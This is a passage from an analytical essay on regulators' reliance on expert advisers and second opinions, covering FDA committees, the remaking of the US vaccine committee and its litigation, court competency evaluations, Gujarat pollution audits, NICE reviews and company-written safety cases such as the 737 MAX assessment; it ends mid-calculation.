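In the summer of 2025 the FDA also tried another format, holding two "expert panels", one on antidepressants in pregnancy and one on hormone therapy for menopause. Critics found them one-sided, and Diana Zuckerman, who heads a non-profit health research centre, told BioSpace that the agency did not seem to want real differences of opinion. Neither panel reviewed a drug application, so neither produced a vote that the FDA could follow or override.

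The committees returned on 30 April 2026 to consider two AstraZeneca cancer drugs. Members voted 7 to 1 for a new use of Truqap in prostate cancer. They voted 6 to 3 against camizestrant, a breast cancer drug tested in an unusual trial. Patients switched to it when a test detected a particular tumour mutation, before scans showed their cancer growing. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official who attended without a vote, said members kept returning to the lack of a survival benefit, though the trial was too small to detect one. She would have voted for the drug, but thought the agency should have asked for a broader discussion of how to test this switching strategy.

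Disputes over the two July meetings were about whether the FDA truly wanted advice. It scheduled the RP1 meeting three days before its deadline of Sunday 2 August. The agency's practice is to move a weekend deadline to the preceding Friday, which left one day to consider the vote. The FDA announced no decision by then. BioSpace quotes Don Fink, a former FDA reviewer, who thought the agency had already decided on a third refusal and had written its briefing document to support it. His prediction proved wrong when the FDA approved RP1 within the week.

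The FDA and Capricor disagreed about how to analyse the deramiocel trial. Reviewers judged it by version 1.1 of the statistical plan, which was in force when the trial began. Linda Marbán, Capricor's chief executive, called that an unsigned draft and said version 3.0 was final before the company learned which patients had received the drug. The FDA said version 3.0 came afterwards. According to BioSpace, reviewers also objected that the company had not submitted the final plan for review before reapplying. The order of events mattered because changing the analysis after seeing results can turn a failed trial into a success, but a committee of doctors meeting for one day was badly placed to establish it. The company says it had asked the FDA for a meeting weeks earlier. Janet Turk Wittes, a trials expert on the committee, explained a no vote by calling the results very fragile.

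### Replacing the advisers

Since 1964 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on who should receive which vaccine. Small work groups gather evidence, usually over several months, and the full committee votes in public. The CDC director then adopts, changes or rejects the committee's recommendation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026), directors formally adopted most of its recommendations before 2025.

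Congress has tied several programmes to these votes, much as regulators once tied bank rules to credit ratings, although here a public official usually has to act on the opinion before it takes effect.

| Programme | Link to the committee |
|---|---|
| Most private health insurance | Must cover, at no charge, vaccines with a committee recommendation in effect, which under the regulations means one the CDC director has adopted |
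| Medicaid, for people on low incomes | Must cover vaccines the committee recommends |
| Vaccines for Children, for children who are uninsured, poorly insured or eligible for Medicaid, and for American Indian and Alaska Native children | Buys vaccines from a list that the committee itself sets |
| Veterans' health care | Follows the committee's schedule |

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became US health secretary in February 2025. On 27 May he ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. The government does not dispute that nobody consulted the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, according to a federal district court ruling, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026). On 9 June Kennedy dismissed all 17 committee members, saying this would restore public trust in vaccines,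 and named the first replacements two days later. He also removed medical societies from the committee's work groups, calling them special interest groups.

The new committee voted in June against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. In September it moved COVID vaccines from routine use to "shared clinical decision-making", in which patients or parents decide with a clinician and vaccination is not the default. In December it voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for newborns whose mothers test negative. The CDC adopted all of these changes.

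The director's freedom to refuse had meanwhile come under pressure. According to GIH (2026), an association of health funders, Susan Monarez lost her job as CDC director in August 2025, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her, for refusing to pre-approve Kennedy's vaccine directives. Three senior CDC leaders resigned.

On 5 January 2026 the acting director, Jim O'Neill, approved a new childhood schedule that cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for all children from 17 to 11. He acted on the recommendation of three other health officials. This time the committee had no vote, even though Kennedy had chosen its members. President Trump had ordered a comparison with the schedules of "peer, developed nations". The Congressional Research Service found no earlier president who had directed changes to the schedule. Martin Kulldorff, one of the two officials who compiled the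 supporting assessment, had previously sat on the new committee.

The assessment's handling of rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children, shows what the usual process might have added. The assessment drew heavily on Denmark, which does not recommend the vaccine to all infants because Danish children very rarely die of the infection. Finland, Norway and Sweden, where the disease was about as common, do recommend it. Before the committee recommended the vaccine in 2006, rotavirus put 55,000 to 70,000 young children in the United States in hospital each year and killed 20 to 60. One analysis found that hospital admissions for the disease had fallen by a median of 80% by 2017. A government could reasonably care more about deaths than hospital stays. But the committee's own method requires members to weigh both the burden of disease and the harm from more infections, and the Congressional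 Research Service found that the assessment contained little about the American burden and no detailed account of that harm.

### The court case and the argument that the committee only advises

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy concluded that they were likely to show that both the new January schedule and the remaking of the committee were unlawful. He suspended the schedule, the challenged votes and 13 of the 15 current appointments. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires an advisory committee to be "fairly balanced". AJMC (2026) reports that Murphy found that only six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, and that a committee of non-experts could not represent the views of the relevant scientists. Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee*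 (2026) explains that the medical groups could sue over the membership because they had lost their places in the work groups.

Before ruling, Murphy (2026) asked in *Scheduling Order* whether the vaccine committee was still advisory. The Supreme Court noted in 2025 that another health panel, the Preventive Services Task Force, stopped being an advisory committee when Congress let it issue binding recommendations. If the same were true of the vaccine committee, the balance requirement would not apply to it. The medical groups therefore argued that its recommendations take effect only when the CDC director adopts them.

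The government now uses much the same point against them. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, written for the Justice Department, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argue that the committee's recommendations "bind no one until the Director adopts them". An appointment to the committee is one step further from any legal effect, so in their view it is not a final action that a court can review. They argue that doctors or patients harmed by a bad recommendation should challenge the director's decision to adopt it.

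Woodward and Zorn write in the same motion that the judge has "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system" and that new vaccines for the autumn cannot join the schedule without a committee vote. They had good reason to stress this, since they wanted a quick hearing. A director can reject a recommendation but may be unable to trigger insurance coverage without one, so the committee may be able to block coverage even though its advice is not binding. The government had argued earlier, in *Defendants’ Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), that the CDC may change its recommendations without consulting the committee. That may be right for the published schedule, but the Congressional Research Service thought it unclear whether six vaccines that the January schedule changed would still have had a committee recommendation "in effect" for private insurance.

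The argument that the committee is purely advisory is weakest for Vaccines for Children, where the statute refers to the committee's list. It also assumes that the director is free to reject the committee's advice, which is hard to reconcile with Monarez's removal. When the committee's members share the secretary's views and the director can lose the job for resisting them, the committee has more influence on policy than its legal status implies.

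The government appealed in April, but only against the suspension of the 13 appointments. At the hearing on 6 October the three appeal judges questioned the medical groups sharply. According to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained what authorised the order. Murphy had relied on a power to postpone agency actions, and these appointments had already taken effect. Another judge, William Kayatta, asked whether the paediatricians would still be injured if the 13 members adopted exactly the recommendation the paediatricians wanted. Their lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced. Malone and Glasspool Malone, in *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, treat that answer as a sign of how far the claim reaches. Robert Malone was one of Kennedy's appointees, but Kayatta's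 question is a good one. The best answer may be that readers have no reason to believe a recommendation from an unqualified committee, even when it happens to be right. That is a serious loss to doctors, though possibly not one a court can remedy.

*ACIP Goes Back to Court*, by Glasspool Malone and Malone, raises the stronger objection that other administrations have also replaced committee members. In 2021 the head of the EPA dismissed the members of its clean-air committee, whose advice on ozone and fine particles had led to lawsuits, and those of its general science board. Dismissed members sued over balance and lost. The Trump administration then removed the Biden-era members in 2025. These cases support the power to remake a committee after an election, but they don't answer Murphy's finding that officials had skipped the screening earlier administrations used to choose vaccine experts.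 If each new administration appoints its own scientists, though, a regulator can follow its committee's advice faithfully and learn very little beyond what it already thought.

The committee has not met in 2026, and its next meeting is due on 24 to 26 February 2027. *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (thevaccinecourt, 2026) reported no decision on the appeal docket as of 10 November. In May, Kennedy signed a new charter for the committee, which left the secretary full control over membership and meetings, according to CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026). The CDC has since invited nominations, but Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reported that Kennedy had seated no replacements by early December. The administration says it fears that the court would block new members as well.

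This has started to affect patients. On 5 August the FDA approved Moderna's mFLUSIVA, the first mRNA flu vaccine, for adults aged 50 and over. Medicare covers it because federal law requires Medicare to cover flu vaccines. Private insurers don't have to cover it without a committee vote, so some people aged 50 to 64 may have to pay for it themselves, although the usual flu vaccines remain free.

Many of those who used to follow the committee now defer to someone else. From 1995 to 2024 the main societies of paediatricians and family doctors endorsed the federal childhood schedule. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) now publishes its own schedule, which 12 other health groups endorse. By 20 January 2026, 28 states, counting Washington, DC, planned to follow the AAP's guidance, and few of them could have assessed 17 vaccines themselves.

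### What outsiders can see afterwards

An agency can raise its rate of agreement with its advisers without changing any of its decisions. Suppose it makes 20 decisions in a year, and its advisers would oppose four of them. If it asks about all 20 and overrides the advisers on those four, its agreement rate is 80%. If it doesn't ask about the four, or replaces the advisers with people who share its views, the rate is 100%. By this measure, the CDC of late 2025 would appear highly deferential to experts, since it adopted all the new committee's votes that the medical groups later challenged.

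In all these cases officials held views that did not come from their advisers. FDA leaders had their own reading of the amyloid evidence, British ministers had a policy on antisocial behaviour, and Kennedy had firm opinions about vaccines before taking office. None of them based the decision on a record of the adviser's past mistakes. Tidmarsh, for example, complained about redundancy and workload. Fear of blame evidently did not hold these officials back, nor did they follow the model of checking in the previous section, in which a regulator reacts when errors come to light. Advisers can lose their influence without becoming less accurate, and a change of leadership seems to predict that loss better than errors do.

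An override is the easiest of these to detect. Anyone can compare the 2020 vote on aducanumab with the 2021 approval, or the British council's report with the ban, and judge the reasons given. Advisers who object can resign and say why. Replacing a committee is also a public act, and the law requiring balanced committees gave the American medical groups a way to challenge it. After the replacement, however, the minutes record agreement, and readers need to know who the members are to interpret it.

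Deference ends least visibly when a regulator stops asking for advice. The missing vote on the January vaccine schedule was noticeable only because the committee had voted on the schedule every year and several laws refer to its recommendations. Drug committees have no such routine, so a missing meeting is harder to notice. The FDA kept deciding applications between July 2025 and April 2026, but there are no transcripts of outside specialists raising objections to any of them. The FDA did have to explain in its approval letters for new active ingredients why it had skipped a committee, so a researcher could compare its reasons from those nine months with its reasons from earlier years.

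## Whether an independent second opinion reduces dependence

A decision-maker who doubts an adviser can put the same question to someone else, which is a milder step than overriding, dropping or replacing the adviser. The FDA and the European Commission usually consult one body on each question, so their records offer little evidence of what a second opinion would change. Criminal courts are a better test because many judges hear from one expert on a defendant's state of mind, while others hear from two or three who have examined the same person.

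### Courts that hear one expert

A US court may not try someone who is too mentally ill to take part in the trial. Under the test the Supreme Court set in *Dusky v. United States* (1960), the defendant must be able to consult a lawyer "with a reasonable degree of rational understanding" and must understand the proceedings factually and rationally. Someone who can describe a judge's role, but believes that this judge takes orders from the television, would probably fail the test.

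Zapf and Roesch (2012), in a handbook chapter for lawyers, describe how courts decide whether a defendant is competent to stand trial. Either lawyer or the judge can raise a doubt, and most courts then order an evaluation. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews the defendant and assesses whether a mental disorder impairs the abilities needed for trial. A diagnosis doesn't settle the question, since only about half of the evaluated defendants with psychosis are found incompetent. The expert reports to the judge, who decides. If the defendant is incompetent, the court postpones the trial while doctors try to restore competence, usually with medication. About 60,000 American defendants are evaluated each year, according to *How competent are the competency evaluators?* (2011), a post on a forensic psychology blog.

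Freedman (2009) points out in *When is a capitally charged defendant incompetent to stand trial?* that the court decides whether a defendant is competent, so the judge is free to reject a clinician's report. Freedman also doubts that most clinicians know enough about criminal defence to judge whether a client can work with a lawyer on a particular case. Judges usually follow the clinicians anyway. Zapf and Roesch put the agreement rate at "upwards of 90%", and Freedman cites a 2004 study by Zapf and four colleagues in which courts endorsed 99.7% of the experts' recommendations. In the study's title, Zapf and colleagues ask whether courts have "abdicated their responsibility" to clinicians.

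*Court-Ordered Evaluations From a Mental Health Court* (2018) reports even closer agreement between judge and expert in Akron, Ohio. The study covered 80 evaluations, one per case, from a court for defendants with serious mental illness, and the judge agreed with the expert every time. Both found more than three-quarters of these defendants incompetent to stand trial, so the agreement did not result from the court finding everyone competent.

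These judges may have drawn the same conclusions from watching the defendants, but a judge with one report has little to weigh it against. Often neither lawyer disputes the expert's opinion, and the court accepts it. Zapf and Roesch note that competency hearings, though still uncommon, seem to occur more often in places that appoint two experts.

### Courts that hear two or three

In felony cases, Hawaii's courts appoint three experts to assess the defendant's competency, so none works for the prosecution or the defence. One works for the state's health department and the other two are in independent practice. At least one must be a psychiatrist, and the law forbids them to discuss the case with one another. The psychologists Neil Gowensmith, Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini collected 716 of these experts' reports, from 241 cases, and summarised the results in The Jury Expert, a publication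 for trial consultants.

All three experts agreed in 71% of first evaluations and 61% of re-evaluations after treatment. They favoured competence in 73% of first evaluations, so by chance alone all three would have agreed about 41% of the time (0.73³ + 0.27³). They agreed more often than that, so their opinions reflected something about the defendants.

If the question has a right answer, at least one of the three experts is wrong whenever they disagree. They disagreed in 29% of cases, so at least 9.7% of all the opinions (a third of 29%) were wrong. A court that had appointed one of the three at random would have received the minority opinion about one time in ten, and nothing in its files would have shown this. If it followed single reports as often as the courts in the 2004 study did, it would have acted on nearly all of those opinions.

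Indiana's law requires two or three experts. The 2018 study covered 96 defendants in the mental health court of Marion County, Indiana. Each defendant saw two experts. The study also reports how Hawaii's judges ruled in first evaluations.

| Court | What the experts concluded | Share of cases | What the judge decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, three experts | All said competent | 59% | The same in 97% |
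| Hawaii, three experts | All said incompetent | 12% | The same in 100% |
| Hawaii, three experts | Split two to one | 29% | Followed the majority in 78% |
| Indiana, two experts | Both said competent | 27% | The same in 100% |
| Indiana, two experts | Both said incompetent | 47% | The same in 89% |
| Indiana, two experts | One of each | 26% | Competent in 52%, incompetent in 48% |

In the Hawaiian rows combined, judges sided with the majority of the three experts in about 92% of cases, close to the usual figure for courts with one expert. But the overrides were concentrated in cases where the experts disagreed. Judges departed from unanimous experts about 2.5% of the time and from a split panel's majority about 22% of the time.

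Some of that difference may only reflect harder cases, as with the FDA's departures from close votes. Only an experiment could settle how much, such as one that randomly assigned cases to have one court-appointed expert or three. Even so, a judge with a single report would not have known which cases were hard.

Hawaii's judges also departed from the experts in a consistent direction on each question. When they overrode the majority on competency, they usually found the defendant incompetent, in a few cases against all three experts. This protects a defendant from a trial they can't follow. On legal sanity, which concerns the defendant's state of mind at the time of the crime, *How reliable are forensic evaluations of legal sanity?* reports that judges followed the majority in 91% of cases and usually found the defendant sane when they didn't. A judge found a defendant insane against the opinion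 of most of the experts in only one of 91 cases. These judges seem to have used the disagreement to apply their own view of which mistake would be worse. In the *Pfizer* case, the European courts wanted officials, not scientists, to make that kind of judgement.

When the experts disagreed, the judge in the Indiana study had no majority to follow. In those 25 cases, the judge found 13 defendants competent and 12 incompetent, and the study does not explain how the judge chose. A second expert can therefore force a judge to decide between conflicting opinions without making a good decision any easier.

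On Hawaii's panels of three experts, one expert's change of mind would alter the majority only if the other two disagreed. They did so in two-thirds of the cases where the panel split, or 19% of first evaluations. If judges respond mainly to the majority, a single expert has about a fifth of the power over the outcome that they would have in a court that always follows one report. Judges could still rely on the panel as a whole as much as they would on a single expert.

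### What a disagreement can tell a judge

Hawaii also asks three experts whether to release state hospital patients whom courts have found not guilty by reason of insanity. The experts agreed in only 53% of 62 cases. Judges released 43 of the patients, and researchers followed them for up to three years. Of the patients whom all three experts had thought ready, 34.5% returned to hospital, close to the usual rate, compared with 71.4% of those on whom the experts had disagreed.

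No individual report contained this warning, because each expert concluded only that the patient was or wasn't ready. A judge could see it only by comparing the reports.

The sample is very small. The percentages fit ten returns among 29 patients in one group and ten among 14 in the other. If both groups had the same risk, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 5% of the time. Three fewer returns in the second group would have lowered its rate from 71% to 50%. A return to hospital also isn't the same as a violent act, and may sometimes mean that supervising staff noticed a problem early.

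Experts can also disagree because the question is unclear. Under Hawaii's law, evaluators judge whether a patient can "be safely managed in the community", with little further guidance. When 46 certified evaluators ranked 21 factors, past violence was the only one that more than half of them placed among the most important. They also split almost evenly over what the legal question meant. Consulting more experts would only reproduce this confusion, but a clearer law might reduce it.

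Waiting can sometimes reduce disagreement between experts. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Less than 20% Total Agreement between Independent Evaluators* summarises a study of 240 Hawaiian cases in which three experts gave the same diagnoses, across six broad categories, 18.3% of the time. Experts disagreed more about defendants they saw within the first two weeks, perhaps because symptoms had not yet settled.

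Evaluators also disagree outside Hawaii. *Translational Application of a Neuro-Scientific Multi-Modal Approach Into Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation* cites a pooled kappa of 0.41 for opinions on sanity across earlier studies, well below the 0.68 between the FDA and its committees. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* describes psychiatrists who rated the same disability claimants' capacity for work. After a disappointing first round, the researchers trained a new group more intensively. Its ratings were closer together, but the researchers still considered the disagreement unacceptable for decisions about benefits. Claimants who see only one psychiatrist can't know how another would have rated them.

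Gowensmith and colleagues suggest seeking a second opinion in complex cases, but a court with one report often can't tell which cases are complex. A court could instead appoint two experts to every case and a third only if they disagree, which would be cheaper than always appointing three. On Hawaii's figures, the first two would disagree 19% of the time, so the court would need an average of 2.2 reports per case and would always reach the same majority as with three. It would miss about a third of the splits, because in those cases the third expert would have been the dissenter.

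### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Unlike court experts in Hawaii, factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a stake in the outcome. A 1996 court order required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could work at the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence.

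*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors must have skipped some measurements. Auditors reported that particle emissions from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit at 93% of plants, and only just within it at 73% of plants. When independent engineers measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit.

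The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They picked about half at random for a new system and left the rest with the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
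- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system, in which the plant neither chose nor paid its auditor, cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more pollution under the new one, so the change can't be explained simply by the new system attracting more honest auditors.

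About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Better information helped because the regulator was prepared to act on it. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's habit of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

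The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers didn't vary it at random. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still placed 39% of plants just within the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

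The experiment also suggests that regulators should not always become less dependent on their advisers. Before it, Gujarat's regulator gave the audits only a cursory review because officials assumed they were inaccurate. Independent checks gave it reports worth relying on. According to 3ie, which helped fund the research, the regulator's revised audit rules of January 2015 cited the findings. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules adopted random assignment and double-checking.

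### Academics who rework the company's sums

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which medicines the National Health Service in England should pay for. The company that makes a drug submits the evidence, including a cost model that it built itself. The model's main result is a ratio:

cost per QALY = extra cost of the new drug / extra QALYs it provides

A QALY, or quality-adjusted life-year, is a year of life in full health. A drug that costs £10,000 more than the current treatment and adds half a QALY costs £20,000 per QALY, which NICE would normally consider good value.

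NICE sends each submission to one of nine independent academic groups, which criticises it and, if useful, reruns the model with different assumptions. Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus (2017), in *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses*, examined 100 appraisals completed between 2009 and 2014. In 93 of them the academics produced at least one new estimate of the drug's value, and the average was between eight and nine estimates.

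The academics corrected an outright error in the company's model in 35% of those 93 reports. Most reports also contained judgement-based changes, which could have far more effect than the error corrections. In one appraisal of the cancer drug pemetrexed, correcting an arithmetic error raised the cost per QALY from £33,732 to £33,817, while all the academics' changes together raised it to £47,239.

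The committee that advises NICE usually publishes a draft recommendation, takes comments and then issues a final one. Carroll and colleagues looked for passages in which the committee explicitly cited the academics' new estimates as a reason for its recommendation. They found clear influence in 55 of 76 drafts (72%) and 44 of 93 final documents (47%). In 33 of the 81 appraisals with a draft, companies had claimed a cost below £20,000 per QALY, but the committee accepted such a figure at the draft stage in only nine.

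These numbers don't measure how often the academics reversed a decision. The committee might have rejected a weak submission without help, and citing a report in a passage doesn't prove that the report was decisive. The researchers also came from universities that had done nearly a third of the reviews, although neither team assessed its own.

The academics seem to have less influence on final recommendations than on drafts, mostly because companies respond to the drafts. Only 14 of the 81 drafts were favourable, compared with 72 of the 100 final recommendations, some of which were for a restricted group of patients. Between the two stages, companies usually reworked their models. In 23 cases they offered a discount, after which 15 of the recommendations improved.

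Like the Gujarati plants, the maker of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, changed its behaviour because somebody was checking. The company put the drug's cost at £18,883 per QALY compared with warfarin, the older treatment. The academics ran 21 analyses of that comparison, with results of up to £62,568, and the committee accepted that the true figure might be that high. After further work, the committee settled on a range of £2,870 to £29,500 and recommended the drug.

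### What makes a review useful

The strongest evidence is on who chooses and pays the reviewer, because in Gujarat the same audit firms gave different answers under different arrangements. Duflo and colleagues argue that choosing and paying have to change together. If a central fund pays but the plant still picks the auditor, the plant can look for a lenient one. If an authority picks the auditor but the fee doesn't cover the work, the auditor will skip it, and without rechecks a plant could still offer a bribe.

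Where the parties to a dispute must hire their own experts, a court can still reduce the experts' dependence on them. In a review summarised in CONCEPT Professional Training's *Why Do Forensic Experts Disagree?*, Guarnera, Murrie and Boccaccini treat experts' lack of independence from whoever requests their services as a main cause of unreliable opinions. According to Mad in America, they propose, among other things, that experts should not know which side has hired them.

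Experts who work together almost never disagree. In a 1980 Michigan study, pairs of psychologists jointly interviewed 44 defendants and reached the same conclusion on every one. In New York City in 1996, where joint interviews were common, two experts disagreed on one defendant out of 188. In a 1998 Utah study, pairs of evaluations agreed only 82% of the time.

An older New York study seems to contradict this, but the puzzling cases had apparently left its sample before a second psychiatrist could assess them. Two psychiatrists interviewed each defendant separately and disagreed in just 3.3% of 1,071 cases. The clinic had sent about a quarter of its defendants to hospital for a longer assessment because the first psychiatrist was unsure about them.

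NICE's academics, by contrast, have to read the company's submission, because their task is to find its faults. When a second expert should read the first opinion depends on what the decision-maker wants to learn. Reading it first lets the expert explain where it went wrong, but a conclusion reached without it can show how uncertain the question is. A reviewer could do both by writing down a conclusion before opening the first report, but none of these studies tested this.

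A second opinion reduces dependence more when it rests on new evidence. The engineers in Gujarat took their own samples, and each Hawaiian expert examines the defendant. If they had worked only from the first assessor's notes, they would have inherited any mistakes in them. NICE's academics mostly rework evidence that the company has supplied or that others have published. They can find an arithmetic error or an optimistic assumption, but they can't rerun the trial. Anyone who reviews an AI developer's safety case using only the developer's own test results has the same limitation.

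The case for publishing second opinions is plausible but has less evidence behind it. Gujarat's audits became more accurate even though the reports went only to the plant and the regulator, so publication isn't essential for honest measurement. It does more to show how the decision-maker used the advice. Carroll and colleagues could trace the academics' influence because NICE's committees publish their reasons, while a regulator that keeps a critical review private can ignore it unnoticed. It matters at least as much that the decision-maker receives every opinion. If a party could commission three experts and submit only the most convenient report, the judge would again have a single, misleading opinion.

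### Whether the dependence only moves

A sceptic could object that a second opinion just gives officials a new authority to follow, since a judge who can't assess one psychologist can't assess three, and a committee that can't check a company's model can't check the academics' version either.

Hawaii's judges followed three unanimous experts almost as faithfully as other judges follow a single one, but agreement among experts is reassuring only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each expert is right 89% of the time and their errors are unrelated. All three will then agree in 71% of cases, as Hawaii's experts did, and the majority will be right in 97%. Suppose instead that they share a blind spot, perhaps from their training, that leads all three to the same wrong answer in 10% of cases, and that in the rest each is right 88% of the time, with unrelated errors. They will still agree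 in about 71% of cases, but the majority will be right in only 86%. A judge could not tell from how often the experts agree whether they share a blind spot.

In Gujarat the regulator came to depend on the engineers who repeated the auditors' readings, and so did the researchers, who treated the engineers' readings as the truth. If the engineers had been corrupt, the experiment would have rewarded auditors for matching corrupt readings. But the regulator gained a source with less reason to lie. The engineers' colleges audited a different class of plant, so the factories they rechecked were not their customers, and a factory couldn't know in advance which readings they would repeat. A reviewer can be useful without being more skilled than the first assessor, as long as the two are unlikely to tell the same lie or make the same mistake.

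NICE's records allow a more direct test. If the committee had merely shifted its deference to the academics, it would have adopted their figures nearly every time. In the 81 drafts, it preferred the academics' estimate 29 times, the company's nine times and a mixture seven times. It settled on no figure in 31 drafts, and its choice was unclear in five. In the final documents, it preferred the academics' estimate 27 times and the company's 23 times. However, the final count includes 19 appraisals that had skipped the draft stage, most of them on drugs that the company had already shown to be cost-effective.

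The committee relied more on the academics than on the company but often accepted neither view, so it was evidently forming some judgement of its own. It could draw on the academics' range of estimates and the assumption behind each one. Hawaii's judges get three sets of reasons as well as three conclusions, although an earlier study of competency reports found that many evaluators gave little or no rationale. An official who receives two conflicting verdicts without reasons is in a much weaker position, and may have no better way to choose between them than to ask for a third.

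## When the company being regulated writes the safety assessment

NICE's academics start from the drug maker's model. Similarly, a company that wants to sell an aircraft, run an oil platform or keep a weedkiller on the market usually writes the first safety assessment. Often nobody reworks that assessment as NICE's academics rework the drug maker's model, and officials decide how much of it to check.

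Unlike a member of an expert committee, the company profits from approval, and it controls the evidence. Suppose a product is unsafe and each test has a 50% chance of revealing it. If the company runs one test and submits the result, the regulator will catch the problem half the time. If the company can run four tests and choose which result to submit, it will have at least one clean result 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). A regulator could treat any missing result as a bad sign, but only if it knows that the company ran the test.

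The company also decides when it has changed the product enough to need a new assessment. A safety assessment that was accurate when officials read it can therefore be wrong by the time the product is on sale.

### Why regulators let companies assess themselves

The people who designed a system usually understand it best. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, lets Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf. A team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined this arrangement in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Although the team was investigating a certification that had gone badly wrong, it noted that most aviation authorities delegate in this way because it gives them a pool of expertise. The team thought extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety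 if the regulator stays involved. It also pointed out that only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years.

Regulators could not easily replace the company's staff with their own. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit in 2019, and 45 worked in the FAA office that oversaw it. To match the unit, the FAA would have had to enlarge that office more than thirtyfold and would probably have had to recruit many of the engineers from Boeing or its suppliers.

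Writing the assessment may also make a company think harder about its own hazards. On 6 July 1988 workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that a government inspection shortly before the disaster had been far too superficial to test the platform's safety. He recommended that operators write a safety case for each installation, and that a regulator accept it before the installation could operate. Britain made this law in 1992.

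*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In this style of regulation, the government sets goals and the company argues that it has met them, so the argument can fit a design that no rule anticipated. Feakins and colleagues stress that engineers are supposed to start the safety case early in development and revise it until they retire the system. Otherwise it becomes what critics call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already believed.

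There is little firm evidence that safety cases work. No British offshore installation has suffered a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but Cullen's reforms also brought in a new regulator, and operators fitted better shutdown valves and tightened their maintenance procedures, any of which could account for the improvement. Between 2004 and 2007 the regulator inspected nearly 100 installations, all with accepted safety cases, and found that safety equipment on many of them was poorly maintained. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the use of safety cases in 2011 and found hardly any careful evaluation of their effect. She also worried that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look mainly for evidence that it is.

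### The hazard rating of the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX was an update of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its new, larger engines tended to push the nose even higher when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS used readings from one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

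Manufacturers rate the effect of a system failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a higher rating obliges them to build in more protection. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest level. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examined the reasoning behind this rating in its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, correct it immediately, and switch off the system if it kept moving. These assumptions followed FAA guidance.

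Boeing tested the rating by moving the stabiliser in a flight simulator and watching how pilots responded. It did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off a vibrating control column and conflicting speed and altitude warnings. The pilots in the simulator therefore had only one problem to deal with instead of several at once.

In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could also work at low speeds. The maximum movement in one activation rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. According to the NTSB, Boeing had pilots assess the hazard again in a simulator and kept the same rating.

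The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives the speed of the stabiliser as 0.27 degrees per second and Boeing's assumed reaction time as four seconds, which makes the effect of the change easy to calculate:

time to reach the limit = maximum movement / speed

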